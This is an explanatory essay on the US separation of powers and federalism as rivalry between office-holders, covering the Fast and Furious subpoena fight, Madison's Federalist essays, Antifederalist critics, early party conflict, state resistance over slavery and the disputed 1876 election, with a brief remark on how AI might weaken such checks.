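# Separation of powers and federalism as rivalry between office-holders, and what AI could do to it

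## The offices that check one another

The separation of powers divides government among several offices so that no single person or body does all three of making the law, carrying it out and judging disputes under it. Federalism divides power again, between a national government and the governments of states or provinces. In the United States, both divisions let office-holders obstruct one another. A check is a power that one office-holder can use to stop, expose or punish what another does.

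One example began in 2009, when the federal firearms bureau and prosecutors in Phoenix started Operation Fast and Furious, in which agents let illegal buyers take guns into Mexico to track where the guns went. In December 2010 a bullet from one of those guns killed an American law enforcement agent. In February 2011 the Justice Department told a senator that no one had used the tactic, a denial it withdrew ten months later. Meanwhile, a House committee investigating the operation issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. The department handed over many records but withheld all those made on or after the day of the false denial, and in June 2012 the president claimed executive privilege, a qualified right to keep the executive's internal deliberations confidential. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt, the committee sued, and in January 2016 a judge ordered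 the department to produce the records.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2016) settled less than that outline suggests. The judge agreed that the privilege can cover an agency's private discussion of how to answer Congress, but found it overcome in this case because the department had conceded that the investigation was legitimate and its own inspector general had already published the substance of the emails. The department was still withholding 10,446 documents in whole or in part, 5,342 of them under the privilege, and the court left most of the others to negotiation. The court made no finding of wrongdoing. By then, more than four years had passed since the subpoena, and Holder had left office. According to the Associated Press' *Federal judge rejects Justice Department's executive privilege claim* (2016), House Republicans had brought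 both the subpoena and the lawsuit against a Democratic administration. Five House Democrats had asked the court to stay out of the dispute.

### Who holds the offices, and what they can do

Articles I and II, in GovInfo's *Constitution of the United States of America*, set different election schedules for the House, the Senate and the president. Under Article III, in the National Archives text, federal judges have no fixed terms and do not face election. State governors and attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers, also have real leverage over the federal government.

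| Office | How the holder gets and keeps the post | Main powers over the others |
|---|---|---|
| President | Electors from each state choose the president for four years; nobody may win more than two elections | Veto bills, nominate judges and senior officials, direct federal agencies, command the armed forces |
| House of Representatives | Voters in each district elect a member every two years | Refuse money, subpoena, impeach |
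| Senate | Voters in each state elect two senators for six years, with a third of the seats up every two years | Refuse money, subpoena, confirm or reject nominees, try impeachments |
| Federal courts | The president nominates and the Senate confirms; judges serve "during good Behaviour", and Congress cannot cut their pay | Set aside laws and executive acts, order officials to comply |
| Governors | State voters elect them for four years, or two in New Hampshire and Vermont | Run the state's agencies, decline to administer federal programs, command the National Guard when it is not under federal control |
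| State attorneys general | Voters elect them in 43 states; elsewhere the governor, the legislature or the state supreme court chooses | Sue the federal government in the state's name |

Most of these powers are powers to refuse. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only when two-thirds of each house pass it again, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain any veto. Money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that authorises spending, so either house can block a program's funding by refusing to pass one. Appropriations for the army may not run longer than two years, so every president has to ask Congress to renew them. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees for cabinet secretary, ambassador or judge.

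Congress has difficulty enforcing subpoenas against executive officials. The Constitution does not mention subpoenas; the courts have inferred the power from Congress's need for information when it legislates. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas*, published in March 2019, describes two main ways of enforcing one against an unwilling official, both of which depend on another branch. Congress can refer the official for criminal contempt, but the prosecutors work for the executive. The House referred four current or former officials between 2008 and 2014, and the executive took none of them to a grand jury. Congress can also sue, as it did over Fast and Furious, but it must then wait for the courts. Each house can still have its own sergeant-at-arms arrest a defiant witness, though neither appears to have used this older power since the 1930s. Committees nonetheless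 get most of what they request, because agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and authority and on the Senate to confirm their leaders.

Impeachment is the most severe check and the one least constrained by law. The House brings charges and the Senate tries them, with conviction requiring two-thirds of the members present. The penalty is limited to removal and a bar on future office, though ordinary prosecution can follow. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted in a separate report on impeachment that the power is "largely immune from judicial review". Judges are thus unlikely to overturn a decision by Congress to impeach on weak grounds or to ignore strong ones, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what the members want.

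Courts have the opposite limitation. Judicial review, the power to hold a law or an executive act unlawful, is broad. The judge in the Fast and Furious case relied on a line of precedent going back to 1803 to say that courts have a duty to interpret the law even when the other two branches are in dispute. But a court cannot open an inquiry on its own, because somebody with a legal stake has to sue first.

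State attorneys general often check the federal government. The National Association of Attorneys General lists control of the state's litigation among their most important functions, and most of them are elected by voters, not appointed by the governor. *State Attorneys General Are More Influential Than Ever* (2024), by the government-relations firm MultiState, describes politically aligned attorneys general working together against federal policy. Governors can act less visibly, through their command of state agencies, which the National Governors Association describes in *Powers and Authority*. Federal programs often rely on such agencies to run them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state officers to administer a federal program, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. The federal government can offer states money to cooperate,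 but a state can turn it down.

### Functions, means and motives

"Separation of powers" commonly covers several ideas. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes the separation of functions (legislating, administering and judging are different jobs), the division of power (nobody should hold too much of it) and checks and balances (one office's action should need another's agreement). Waldron focuses on functions. He argues that before the state acts against a particular person, a legislature should have laid down a general rule for everyone, and a court should have found that this person's conduct falls under it. In his view, exercising power in these stages treats people with more respect than a single decision to act against them.

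That is a good reason for dividing functions, but it does not depend on rivalry. It would hold even if legislators, ministers and judges were old friends who never disagreed. Giving each office the means to resist the others, such as the veto, the power over money and the subpoena, is a further step. An office-holder may have ample means and no wish to use them, so the last ingredient is motive, which Waldron's list does not separate out. Madison, in *Federalist 51*, the 1788 essay that gives the classic account, asked for both "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment, which is one office taking over powers that the constitution gives to another.

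The Fast and Furious case shows why motives need to be considered separately from legal means. All House members shared the same constitutional claim to information from the executive. Republicans went to court to enforce it, while five Democrats urged the judge to leave the matter to negotiation. The Democrats may have been sincere, since most such disputes end in negotiation and a loss in court could have weakened Congress's position for years. Even after winning, the committee appealed because it disliked the court's reasoning about privilege. Still, members with the same legal means divided along party lines over whether to use them.

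Office-holders have several motives for checking one another. Some want re-election, and some want a better job. *Does Method Matter?* (2025) finds that elected state attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards. Suing an unpopular president is one way for a candidate to get noticed. Other office-holders feel attached to the institution they serve. According to *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law*, rules and careers produce that attachment in each branch, and reform could strengthen or weaken it. Party loyalty can work strongly against it. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged the conventional account of checks and balances on that ground, according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

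### What counts as abuse of power

Judging whether checks work requires a narrower definition of "abuse of power" than the common one, which covers almost any decision people dislike. In the narrower sense, an office-holder abuses power by breaking the legal limits of the office, by entrenching themselves in it, or by harming people who cannot answer back.

Breaking legal limits is the easiest to recognise. Examples include spending money that Congress has not appropriated and defying a final court order. Encroachment usually falls in this category too, although the boundary between two offices is often disputed.

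Entrenchment can be legal. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe it as the ways incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from the normal processes of democratic change. They argue that lawyers have focused on formal devices, such as election rules and amendment procedures, and paid too little attention to ordinary policies with the same effect. Their definition is too broad for judging abuse because it covers policies as well as people. The worry about office-holders is that they will make themselves hard to remove when voters dislike them, but the definition could also cover a pension scheme that is hard to repeal because millions of voters like it.

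Harm to people who cannot answer back is the vaguest part, and probably the most important when rivals begin to cooperate. Madison wanted to protect the public from its rulers and also to guard "one part of the society against the injustice of the other part". Almost every law leaves someone worse off, so the test depends on whether those people can answer back. A tax is ordinary politics when the voters who pay it can vote out the legislators who passed it. The same burden on resident foreigners, or on people not yet born, comes closer to abuse, because they cannot vote and may have no ally in any other office. Some cases will remain arguable.

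On this definition, a count of vetoes, subpoenas and lawsuits is not very informative by itself. The committee won its documents in 2016, but no judge found that an official had done wrong. A year with few such actions might mean that officials behaved well or that nobody with subpoena power cared to investigate.

### Unified and divided government

Whether one office scrutinizes another depends a good deal on who won the last elections. Government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, and divided when the president's party lacks a majority in at least one house. The Republicans have had unified government since January 2025. In the elections of November 3, 2026, the Democrats won both houses, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Divided government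 therefore begins in January 2027.

The change gives the president's opponents some checks but not others. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that both chambers will investigate President Trump, on matters from the independence of the Justice Department to his family's business interests, and that the steady confirmation of his judges will end. Democrats can do this without Republican votes, and they can also impeach the president, which takes only a House majority. To remove him or override a veto, they would need Republican votes, including about a dozen in the Senate. Either step takes 67 senators if all 100 are present, and an override also takes 290 representatives if every member votes.

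The power to refuse can block good measures as well as bad ones. The Democrats campaigned on the cost of living, and NPR judges that their program may end up as material for the 2028 campaign, since nearly any bill will need Trump's signature. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether the program is wise. The twelve annual appropriations bills also need agreement between the parties, and when the parties fail to agree, services that both support can stop along with the disputed ones. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two legal scholars whom Waldron answers, doubt for reasons of this kind that the separation of powers still suits the urgent business of a modern state. Its defenders have to show that preventing abuse is worth the loss of the useful policy it blocks.

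Rivals can also escape deadlock by bargaining, and they usually do. "I'll become Mr. Veto," Trump said shortly before the election, "and then at some point we'll probably make deals." Many such deals are harmless or even beneficial. In 1982 the House held the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Anne Burford, in contempt for withholding files. The committees eventually saw the files, partly in exchange for a resolution that in effect withdrew the citation. But a committee chair could also drop an inquiry in return for a federal project back home, leaving the people the inquiry would have protected worse off. That would be collusion, an agreement between office-holders who should check one another, made at the expense of outsiders who have no say in it.

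The list of constitutional powers does not forbid most bargains between rival office-holders, so other things have to prevent them, such as ambition, distrust, the difficulty of keeping a secret, and the next election. AI could alter this arrangement if rival offices came to rely on the same systems for research and judgement, if it made deals between them easier to find and keep, or if it strengthened the executive so much that a president no longer needed anyone's agreement. It is unclear which of these restraints have kept rivals apart so far, and whether they would survive those changes.

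## 1787–1788: Madison's case for rivalry between offices

The best-known argument for setting office-holders against one another comes from *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published between October 1787 and May 1788 under the joint pen name Publius. They wrote the essays to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed Constitution. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, classes them as primarily political documents. Most of the argument appears in numbers 46 to 51, which Madison published over nine days at the start of 1788.

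Madison's opponents, the Antifederalists, wanted the states to reject the Constitution. One of their complaints was that it mixed powers it should have kept apart. The Ashbrook Center's *From Madison to Modern Politics* gives two examples: the president's veto looks like a share in lawmaking, and the Senate's vote on appointments looks like a share in executive power.

### Why written limits fail

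Both sides appealed to Montesquieu, the French jurist whose *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) held up the English constitution as a model of liberty. Montesquieu warned that a ruler who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical ones and execute them tyrannically. Madison, in *The Federalist 47*, agreed, and called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". But he denied that Montesquieu had wanted the three departments of government to be completely separate. In Britain the king appointed the judges and could veto bills, and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Since Montesquieu admired that system, Madison reasoned, he can only have meant that whoever holds the whole power of one department should not also hold the whole power of another. Madison also went through eleven state constitutions and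 found some mixing in every one. Virginia's declared that the departments should be "separate and distinct", yet it had the legislature choose the governor.

This reading was convenient for an advocate of the Constitution, but the rest of the argument depends on it, because a check gives one office a small share in another's job. Madison claimed in *The Federalist 48* that separation cannot last without such shares. The alternative is to write down the boundaries and trust officials to respect them, and he thought that two states had already shown how weak these "parchment barriers" were.

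In Virginia, Thomas Jefferson had complained that all the powers of government ended up with the legislature, and that its 173 members could oppress people as surely as one despot. The governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their posts, so they were unlikely to resist. In Pennsylvania, voters had elected a Council of Censors to check whether officials had obeyed the state constitution. It met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had repeatedly passed public bills without first printing them for people to read. The legislature had also violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. The council found breaches by the executive too, but Madison blamed most of those on the war or the legislature's own wishes.

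Two states are a small sample, and Jefferson, a former governor, had held one of the weaker offices himself. Still, the cases illustrate Madison's view that the limits were clear enough but nobody outside the legislature had both the power and the independence to enforce them.

They also led him to worry most about the legislature, which by modern standards was the wrong office to watch. He argued that because a legislature's powers are wide and vague, it can hide its encroachments "under complicated and indirect measures", while overreach by a president or a court would be obvious at once. Federal statutes have since given the executive wide and vague powers too, so a president now has much the same opportunity to hide encroachments.

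### Why appeals to the people are not enough

If officials ignore written limits, the public might enforce those limits. Jefferson had proposed that any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. Madison, in *The Federalist 49*, accepted that all authority came from the people and that a way to appeal to them should stay open for great occasions. He did not think such appeals would work as the regular remedy.

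One of his reasons was that Jefferson's plan gave no help to a branch when the other two combined against it. Because of the two-thirds rule, an overreaching legislature needed to win over only about a third of another branch's members. Madison moved on quickly because he thought this was a defect in the plan's details. But the same weakness affects any check that needs a supermajority, including conviction after an impeachment.

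His other reasons concerned how the public would judge. Frequent conventions would make the government look defective and weaken the respect that keeps it stable. The legislature would usually win, because legislators were numerous and lived among the voters, while judges and executive officers were few and remote. Leading legislators would probably win seats at the convention too and judge their own conduct. Even when the public sided with the president, Madison expected it to decide by party and personality.

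In *The Federalist 50*, Madison argued that reviews at fixed intervals were no better. If they came often, the quarrels would still be fresh. If they came every ten or twenty years, the prospect of censure would hardly deter anyone, and most abuses would have done their damage or taken root. His example was again Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, several of whose members had held office during the period under review. The council split into two fixed parties, with the same members opposing each other on one unrelated question after another. Madison took this as proof that passion had governed their votes, because people who think freely about many separate questions will agree on some and disagree on others. As far as he knew, the council's decisions had changed nothing in practice, and in at least one case the legislature rejected its ruling and prevailed.

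Madison added that no one should expect or even want a state without parties, since parties would disappear only in a general emergency or when liberty had gone. He had seen party loyalty overwhelm a body whose whole job was to police the boundaries between offices. Yet the essay he published the next day assumed that presidents and legislators would identify with their offices, and his theory did not account for parties.

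### Separate wills, means and motives

In that essay, *Federalist 51*, Madison looked for a remedy inside the government, by arranging the offices so that their holders would keep one another in place. Each department "should have a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. They also should not depend on the others for their pay. If Congress could cut a president's salary at will, the president's independence would be "merely nominal".

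Independence lets officials resist one another but does not give them a reason to. Madison wanted to supply that reason by tying "the interest of the man" to the constitutional rights of the office. If Congress tried to take over appointments that belong to the president, for example, the president would stand to lose influence and could veto the bill. The veto would protect the constitutional boundary even if the president cared only about having jobs to give to allies. The scheme does not require officials to be selfish, but it is supposed to work when they are. Madison still called elections the "primary" control on government and described rivalry as an auxiliary precaution.

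Madison thought the legislature would naturally dominate, so he wanted to weaken it and strengthen the executive. He proposed dividing the legislature into two houses, with different methods of election and as little connection as their common work allowed. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to strengthen the executive, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead a "qualified connection" between the executive and the weaker house, presumably the Senate, which would lead that house to defend the executive's rights. This is an alliance between two offices that are supposed to check each other. Madison hoped that the house would not become "too much detached" from the rights of its own department, but he did not explain what would prevent it.

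Madison also made an exception for judges. His principle that each branch should have a will of its own implied that the people should elect them. But he thought that judges needed unusual qualifications, which mattered more than applying this principle strictly, and that permanent tenure would soon stop them from feeling indebted to whoever had appointed them.

### How the states would resist

Madison argued that federalism would add a "double security," because the state and national governments would control each other and each would also be divided within itself. *The Federalist 46*, published eight days before number 51, describes how the states would control the national government. Madison expected people to feel closer to their state governments, which handled everyday matters and had more jobs to give out. He also expected members of Congress to bring these local loyalties to the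 capital.

Madison argued that if a federal measure was unpopular in one state, its citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, its governor could show displeasure, and its legislature could obstruct the measure. A large state could seriously impede it, and several neighbouring states acting together could create obstructions that the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter". He acknowledged only briefly that states could resist a justified measure in the same ways as an unjustified one.

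Madison thought a federal attack on the authority of all the states would be a "signal of general alarm". Every state government would write to the others and help plan a joint resistance, as the colonies had against Britain, and in the last resort they would fight. He calculated that no country could keep more than one person in a hundred under arms, which limited the United States to an army of 25,000 to 30,000. Against it the states could raise a militia of nearly half a million.

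The military part of this argument has not lasted. The United States now has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, still less than 1% of the population, but the militia has shrunk to a National Guard about a third that size, which the president can call into federal service. The parts about states refusing to cooperate with federal officials and planning together have lasted much better, and state governments still do both.

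### The cost of acting together

The states' resistance works only if many people can join forces quickly, but another part of Madison's case needs them to find that difficult. In *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787, Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, either a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest is hostile to other people's rights or to the lasting interests of the community. He argued that a government has to control the effects of faction, because its causes could be removed only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions. Voting can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction wins the vote. Madison saw two ways to stop a majority faction. Either most people must not come to share the oppressive aim, or those who share it must be "unable to concert and carry into effect schemes of oppression".

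A large republic was supposed to help with both. It contains more interests, so any one of them is less likely to command a majority. If a majority does share a motive to oppress somebody, its members will find it harder in a large country "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison". They have to learn that others want the same thing, agree on a plan, and trust one another to carry it out. Madison added that if they know their purpose is unjust, distrust inhibits communication "in proportion to the number whose concurrence is necessary".

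This kind of distrust can grow quickly as a plot gets larger. Suppose each member has a one-in-twenty chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. A plot of ten people then stays secret about 60 percent of the time, and a plot of fifty about 8 percent. The one-in-twenty figure is only illustrative, and real conspirators are not independent in this way, but larger plots are clearly riskier for the people in them.

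Antifederalists had cited Montesquieu against the idea of a large republic, and Liberty Fund's reader's guide to *The Federalist* treats number 10 as part of the reply. Madison returned to the theme in *Federalist 51*, writing that Rhode Island on its own would suffer so many oppressions by factious majorities that the factions themselves would soon call for a power independent of the people. He thought a power of this kind, such as a hereditary ruler, would be a poor safeguard because it might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred to rely on a society with so many "parts, interests and classes of citizens" that unjust majorities would rarely form.

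On this account, liberty depends partly on how difficult it is for people with a common oppressive aim to coordinate. That difficulty came from distance, numbers, slow communication and mutual suspicion. No official enforces this protection, and it appears in no clause of the Constitution. It would weaken without any change in the law if such people could find and trust one another more easily.

Madison's argument that a large country restrains factions also has gaps. Distrust restrains people who know they are doing wrong, but a majority convinced of its own righteousness can organise in the open. The size of the country also does little to prevent a bargain among a few office-holders. Madison saw part of this problem. He wanted enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few", but not so many that they became a confused multitude. The first Senate was to have only 26 members,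 so eight votes could pass a measure with a bare quorum of 14. Among so few people, rivalry between offices has to provide most of the restraint that distance and numbers provide among the public.

There is also a tension with *Federalist 46*. A country too large for oppressors to organise in might also be too large for people to organise resistance in. Madison did not address this directly, but his essays suggest an answer. State governments already have officers, funds and ways of writing to one another, and people defending their rights need less secrecy than oppressors do. Coordination would then be easier for the defenders than for the oppressors. But an oppressive faction can also capture a state government and use its machinery. Madison conceded that factious leaders might "kindle a flame within their particular States", and relied on the rest of the union to contain it.

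### What the argument takes for granted

Madison never set out in one place the conditions under which rivalry between offices protects anybody. His argument needs at least these:

1. An office-holder's own fortunes rise and fall with the power of the office.
2. Office-holders can see an encroachment in time to respond.
3. Their means of resistance work when they use them.
4. They cannot easily buy one another off.

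A check can fail if any one of these is missing, and Madison had evidence of trouble with most of them. He thought legislatures were good at disguising what they did. The Council of Censors saw the encroachments in Pennsylvania, but its rulings had no effect. He also described the legislature as having "so many means of operating on the motives of the other departments", which comes close to saying that it could buy them.

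The Constitution protects judges' pay and bars Congress from changing the president's pay during the term. Members of Congress may not hold executive office while they serve, so a president cannot win over a senator by offering a cabinet post to hold alongside the Senate seat. The president can still offer a post to a senator who is willing to resign. Such an offer is a side payment, meaning anything of value given to a rival for not using a check. Madison left the subject there, and political economists took it up formally two centuries later.

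### Centinel and Brutus

In October 1787, before Madison wrote any of these essays, a Philadelphia Antifederalist using the name Centinel, probably Samuel Bryan, attacked John Adams's defense of a government of three powers that balance one another. Centinel argued that such a balance needs orders of equal strength, with interests so distinct that no two will ever combine to destroy the third. He wrote that Adams had searched all of recorded history without finding an example. England at least had a king and a hereditary nobility, with real differences of rank, but Centinel argued that even there the only effective check was public opinion. America had no such ranks, and he expected the president to become either the leader of an aristocratic group in the Senate or its tool.

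He preferred a simple government, with a single legislative house and short terms, so that voters would know whom to blame. In a complicated one, he thought, some people would blame the Senate for an abuse and others the House, so the culprits would escape.

*Federalist 51* answers the point about ranks. It expects different elections, terms and duties, rather than social classes, to create rival interests among people from the same society. Madison also had a reply to the case for simple government, because Pennsylvania, one of his two examples of legislative abuse, had a single-house legislature. He gave much less of an answer to Centinel's worry that two powers would combine against the third. He raised the same possibility in *Federalist 49* as an objection to Jefferson's plan, but did not ask whether it applied to his own.

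Brutus, an Antifederalist in New York whose identity is still uncertain, focused on the judges. In essays published in early 1788, he argued that the Supreme Court would have the final say on what the Constitution meant, and that no higher body could correct its mistakes. In England, the House of Lords could reverse a court's judgment. American judges could be removed only through impeachment, which Brutus thought would cover crimes but not bad rulings. He predicted that they would gradually expand federal power at the states' expense, one case at a time, and their own power with it.

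Hamilton, writing as Publius, replied in Federalist 78 and 81. He argued that the courts command neither the army nor the treasury, and need the executive's help to carry out their judgments. A court that sets aside a statute, in his view, is preferring the people's constitution to an act of their representatives, and Congress could impeach judges who deliberately usurped the legislature's authority. This is a good answer to the fear of judicial tyranny, but a weaker one to Brutus's prediction that the courts would expand their power slowly, through many plausible rulings. Such an expansion would give Congress no obvious moment to act, and impeachment is a clumsy remedy for an honest error. The protections that make judges independent of the other branches also leave those branches with few ways to check them.

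### Do officials gain from a stronger branch?

More recent critics have focused on the first of the four conditions, that office-holders do well when their offices grow. Daryl Levinson, in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), argued that courts and scholars wrongly assume that branches of government are bent on expanding their power. Elected officials answer to voters, who care far more about policy than about which branch makes it. A legislator can often do better by handing a difficult decision to an agency, taking credit for the aim and blaming the agency for the results. On this view, officials gain little from enlarging their branch, so their ambition will not reliably check the ambition of officials in other branches.

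Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). According to *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, they hold that the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison wrongly assumed that officials' ambitions would lead them to support their own institutions.

The objection is convincing for Congress. A member of the House is one of 435 and gets only a small share of any power the House gains or defends, but voters may punish that member individually at the next election for fighting a popular president. The party split over the Fast and Furious lawsuit fits this. Congress does sometimes strengthen itself, but one of the clearest examples is eighty years old. In 1946 it cut its committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, and improved their oversight of the executive.

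It is much less convincing for the presidency, which one person holds alone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's administration claimed constitutional authority for several detention and surveillance policies that a friendly Congress would probably have approved by statute. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney had said they wanted to leave the presidency stronger than they found it, and that aim explains the decision not to ask Congress better than policy or party does. Governors and state attorneys general also hold their offices alone, so they too should have more reason than a legislator to defend their offices.

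Levinson's argument also applies more to expanding an office's powers than to defending them, and Madison mainly needed office-holders to defend the powers they had. Senators who see no benefit in new powers may still object to losing their vote on nominations, since they use it to bargain every year. But defending a shared power has the same problem as expanding it, because each member can leave the work to someone else. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) supports Madison's side on different grounds, arguing that critics have underestimated how much conflict inside the parties matters to the constitutional system.

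So the condition holds more strongly for the president than for members of Congress. A president who takes a power from Congress keeps all of it, while the loss is spread over 535 members, few of whom will miss their share enough to fight for it. Madison expected the opposite, that an ambitious legislature would overwhelm a weak executive.

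## 1796–1965: Parties, and what happened when rivals agreed

Madison expected office-holders to identify with their offices. Within ten years most of them identified with a party instead, and the Constitution had made no allowance for that. Each presidential elector cast two votes for president, and the runner-up became vice president. In 1796 this gave John Adams, a Federalist, a vice president who led the opposing party, Thomas Jefferson of the Republicans (a different party from today's). In 1800 every Republican elector voted for both Jefferson and his running mate, so the two tied. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, gave electors a separate vote for each post, so that one party could easily win both.

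A party links offices that the Constitution was designed to keep separate. A president and a senator of the same party court the same voters, give jobs to the same supporters, and suffer together when a scandal breaks. This gives the senator a reason to protect the president even when doing so weakens the Senate. Members of the losing party have a reason to oppose the president, and will use whatever offices they still hold to do it.

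### 1798: the states as an opposition's base

In 1798 the country was close to war with France, and Federalists held the presidency, both houses of Congress and the federal bench. Congress passed laws that let the president expel any noncitizen he thought dangerous. It also passed the Sedition Act, which punished false statements made with intent to defame the government. The House passed it 44 to 41, according to Ohio Civil War Central's *Alien and Sedition Acts*. The Act protected the president and Congress from such statements but not Vice President Jefferson, and it would expire as President Adams's term ended.

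*The Sedition Act Trials* (Ragsdale 2005) counts at least 26 people whom the government prosecuted, all of them opponents of Adams. One of them, Congressman Matthew Lyon of Vermont, won re-election from jail. Federal judges had the secure pay and tenure that Madison wanted for them, but they did not resist the prosecutions. Justice Samuel Chase even gave one jury arguments that he thought the prosecutor should have made.

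Party interest may not fully explain Federalist support for the Sedition Act, since some Federalists evidently believed in it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federalists and the Sedition Act* points out that Federalists tried to renew the Act in early 1801, when it would have protected Jefferson's incoming administration, and lost in the House by only 53 to 49.

Jefferson and Madison had no branch of the federal government on their side, so they secretly drafted protests for the Republican-controlled legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia. Madison's text, in the Jack Miller Center's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions*, called on states to "interpose" against dangerous federal usurpations. Jefferson's draft went further, calling nullification, a state's refusal to treat a federal law as valid, the "rightful remedy". Kentucky's legislators cut the word that year but used it the next. Jefferson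 also wrote that "free government is founded in jealousy, and not in confidence". He said the government had picked the friendless alien as the "safest subject of a first experiment".

The other states gave little help. Dinan notes in *Response to the Virginia Resolutions* that Tennessee and Georgia opposed the Acts without endorsing interposition, while several legislatures rejected the doctrine outright. Massachusetts replied that judging federal laws was a job for the federal courts, which were then convicting Republicans. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions of 1798* reports more sympathy than historians used to recognise, and says that the two houses of the legislature split over repealing the Acts in both Pennsylvania and North Carolina.

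*Partisan Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen 2014) treats the episode as an early case of a national opposition party using state governments as its base against the federal government. Virginia attacked the federal government for partisan reasons, and the states that defended it, which had Federalist leaders, did so for partisan reasons too. Bulman-Pozen does not regard this as a corruption of federalism, because the Constitution divides power without specifying what its holders should use it for. She argues that states can check the federal government even if only some of them resist, and that party conflict gives those states a motive to do so.

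The resolutions freed no one from jail, but they helped the Republicans organise for the election of 1800. After winning it, Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under the Act. But he later suggested that state courts might prosecute a few hostile editors. He had objected more to federal power over the press than to punishing the press, and he distrusted government less once his own party ran it.

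### State power for and against slavery

The Constitution required states to give up people who had escaped from slavery, and an act of 1793 let slaveholders seize them and obtain a certificate of removal from a judge. Baker's *Personal Liberty Laws* describes how northern states obstructed these removals. Their first laws punished the kidnapping of free Black people. Pennsylvania went further in 1820, threatening up to 21 years' hard labour for anyone who carried a person out of the state into slavery, with no clear exception for slaveholders reclaiming fugitives.

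In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court struck down laws of this kind. But it also said that the federal government could not compel state officers to enforce the federal act, much as it would say in 1997 about handgun checks. Massachusetts promptly barred its officers from helping slave-catchers or letting them use its jails, and Pennsylvania and Rhode Island followed.

Congress replied with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. The Act let federal commissioners hear claims, barred alleged fugitives from testifying, and let marshals order bystanders to help. Enforcement was still expensive. Baker recounts that in 1851 more than three hundred men marched one fugitive, Thomas Sims, to a ship in Boston, and that returning him cost the government $20,000. By 1853 slaveholders had recovered about seventy people under the Act, far fewer than escaped each year.

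State resistance grew after 1854, when Congress opened more western territory to slavery. Massachusetts promised alleged fugitives a jury trial and required slaveholders to produce two disinterested witnesses. In Wisconsin a crowd broke Joshua Glover out of jail. The state supreme court freed one of the rescuers, Sherman Booth, and held the federal Act unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859). Wisconsin's Republican legislature then declared the ruling void. Its *Joint Resolution Relative to the Decision of the United States Supreme Court* (reprinted by Teaching American History) borrowed heavily from Kentucky's resolutions, but while Kentucky had complained in 1799 about other state legislatures, Wisconsin blamed "the party which now rules in the councils of the nation".

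Southern politicians had used the same doctrine. South Carolina declared a federal tariff void in 1832, citing the resolutions of 1798. No other state joined it, and Madison objected that he had never meant to let a single state cancel a federal law. By 1850 slaveholders wanted federal commissioners and marshals to override northern legislatures. When South Carolina seceded in 1860, one of its main complaints was that northern states had defied federal law on returning fugitive slaves.

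Party mattered more than geography even in the North. In 1839 a Democratic-controlled Ohio legislature passed a comprehensive fugitive slave law at Kentucky's request (Hur 2012). Hills (2025) argues in *Farm-Bloc Federalism* that in the century after 1832, politicians used doctrines of limited federal power to hold together party coalitions that might otherwise have split. Whichever side has just lost in Washington can use such a doctrine, so it can protect a fugitive or a slaveholder equally well.

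### The settlement of 1877

After the Civil War, federal troops and prosecutors gave Black southerners some protection while they voted and held office. That protection depended on Republicans in Washington, who wanted those votes. In the presidential election of 1876, the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, had 184 undisputed electoral votes, one short of a majority, and the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, had 165. The parties disputed the other 20, nearly all from Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina.

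Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, so neither party could settle the 1876 presidential election alone. Congress created a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices, by votes of 47 to 17 in the Senate and 191 to 86 in the House. The commission split 8 to 7 along party lines each time and awarded every disputed electoral vote to Hayes, the Republican. Some House Democrats tried to delay the count past the end of the president's term, but gave up on March 2, 1877. In April, Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the last two Republican state governments in the South back to barracks, and both governments collapsed.

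C. Vann Woodward argued in *Reunion and Reaction* (1951) that this was a deal. In his account, southern Democrats let the count finish in return for home rule, a cabinet post and federal money for a southern railway, and promised to help a Republican become speaker of the House. Representatives of the two sides did meet at a Washington hotel in late February, and a Tennessee Democrat did join the cabinet. But Allan Peskin replied in *Was There a Compromise of 1877?* (1973) that much of the supposed bargain never happened. The railway got no subsidy and the Democrats elected their own speaker. Woodward answered that the two sides had still made a bargain, even if it was later broken.

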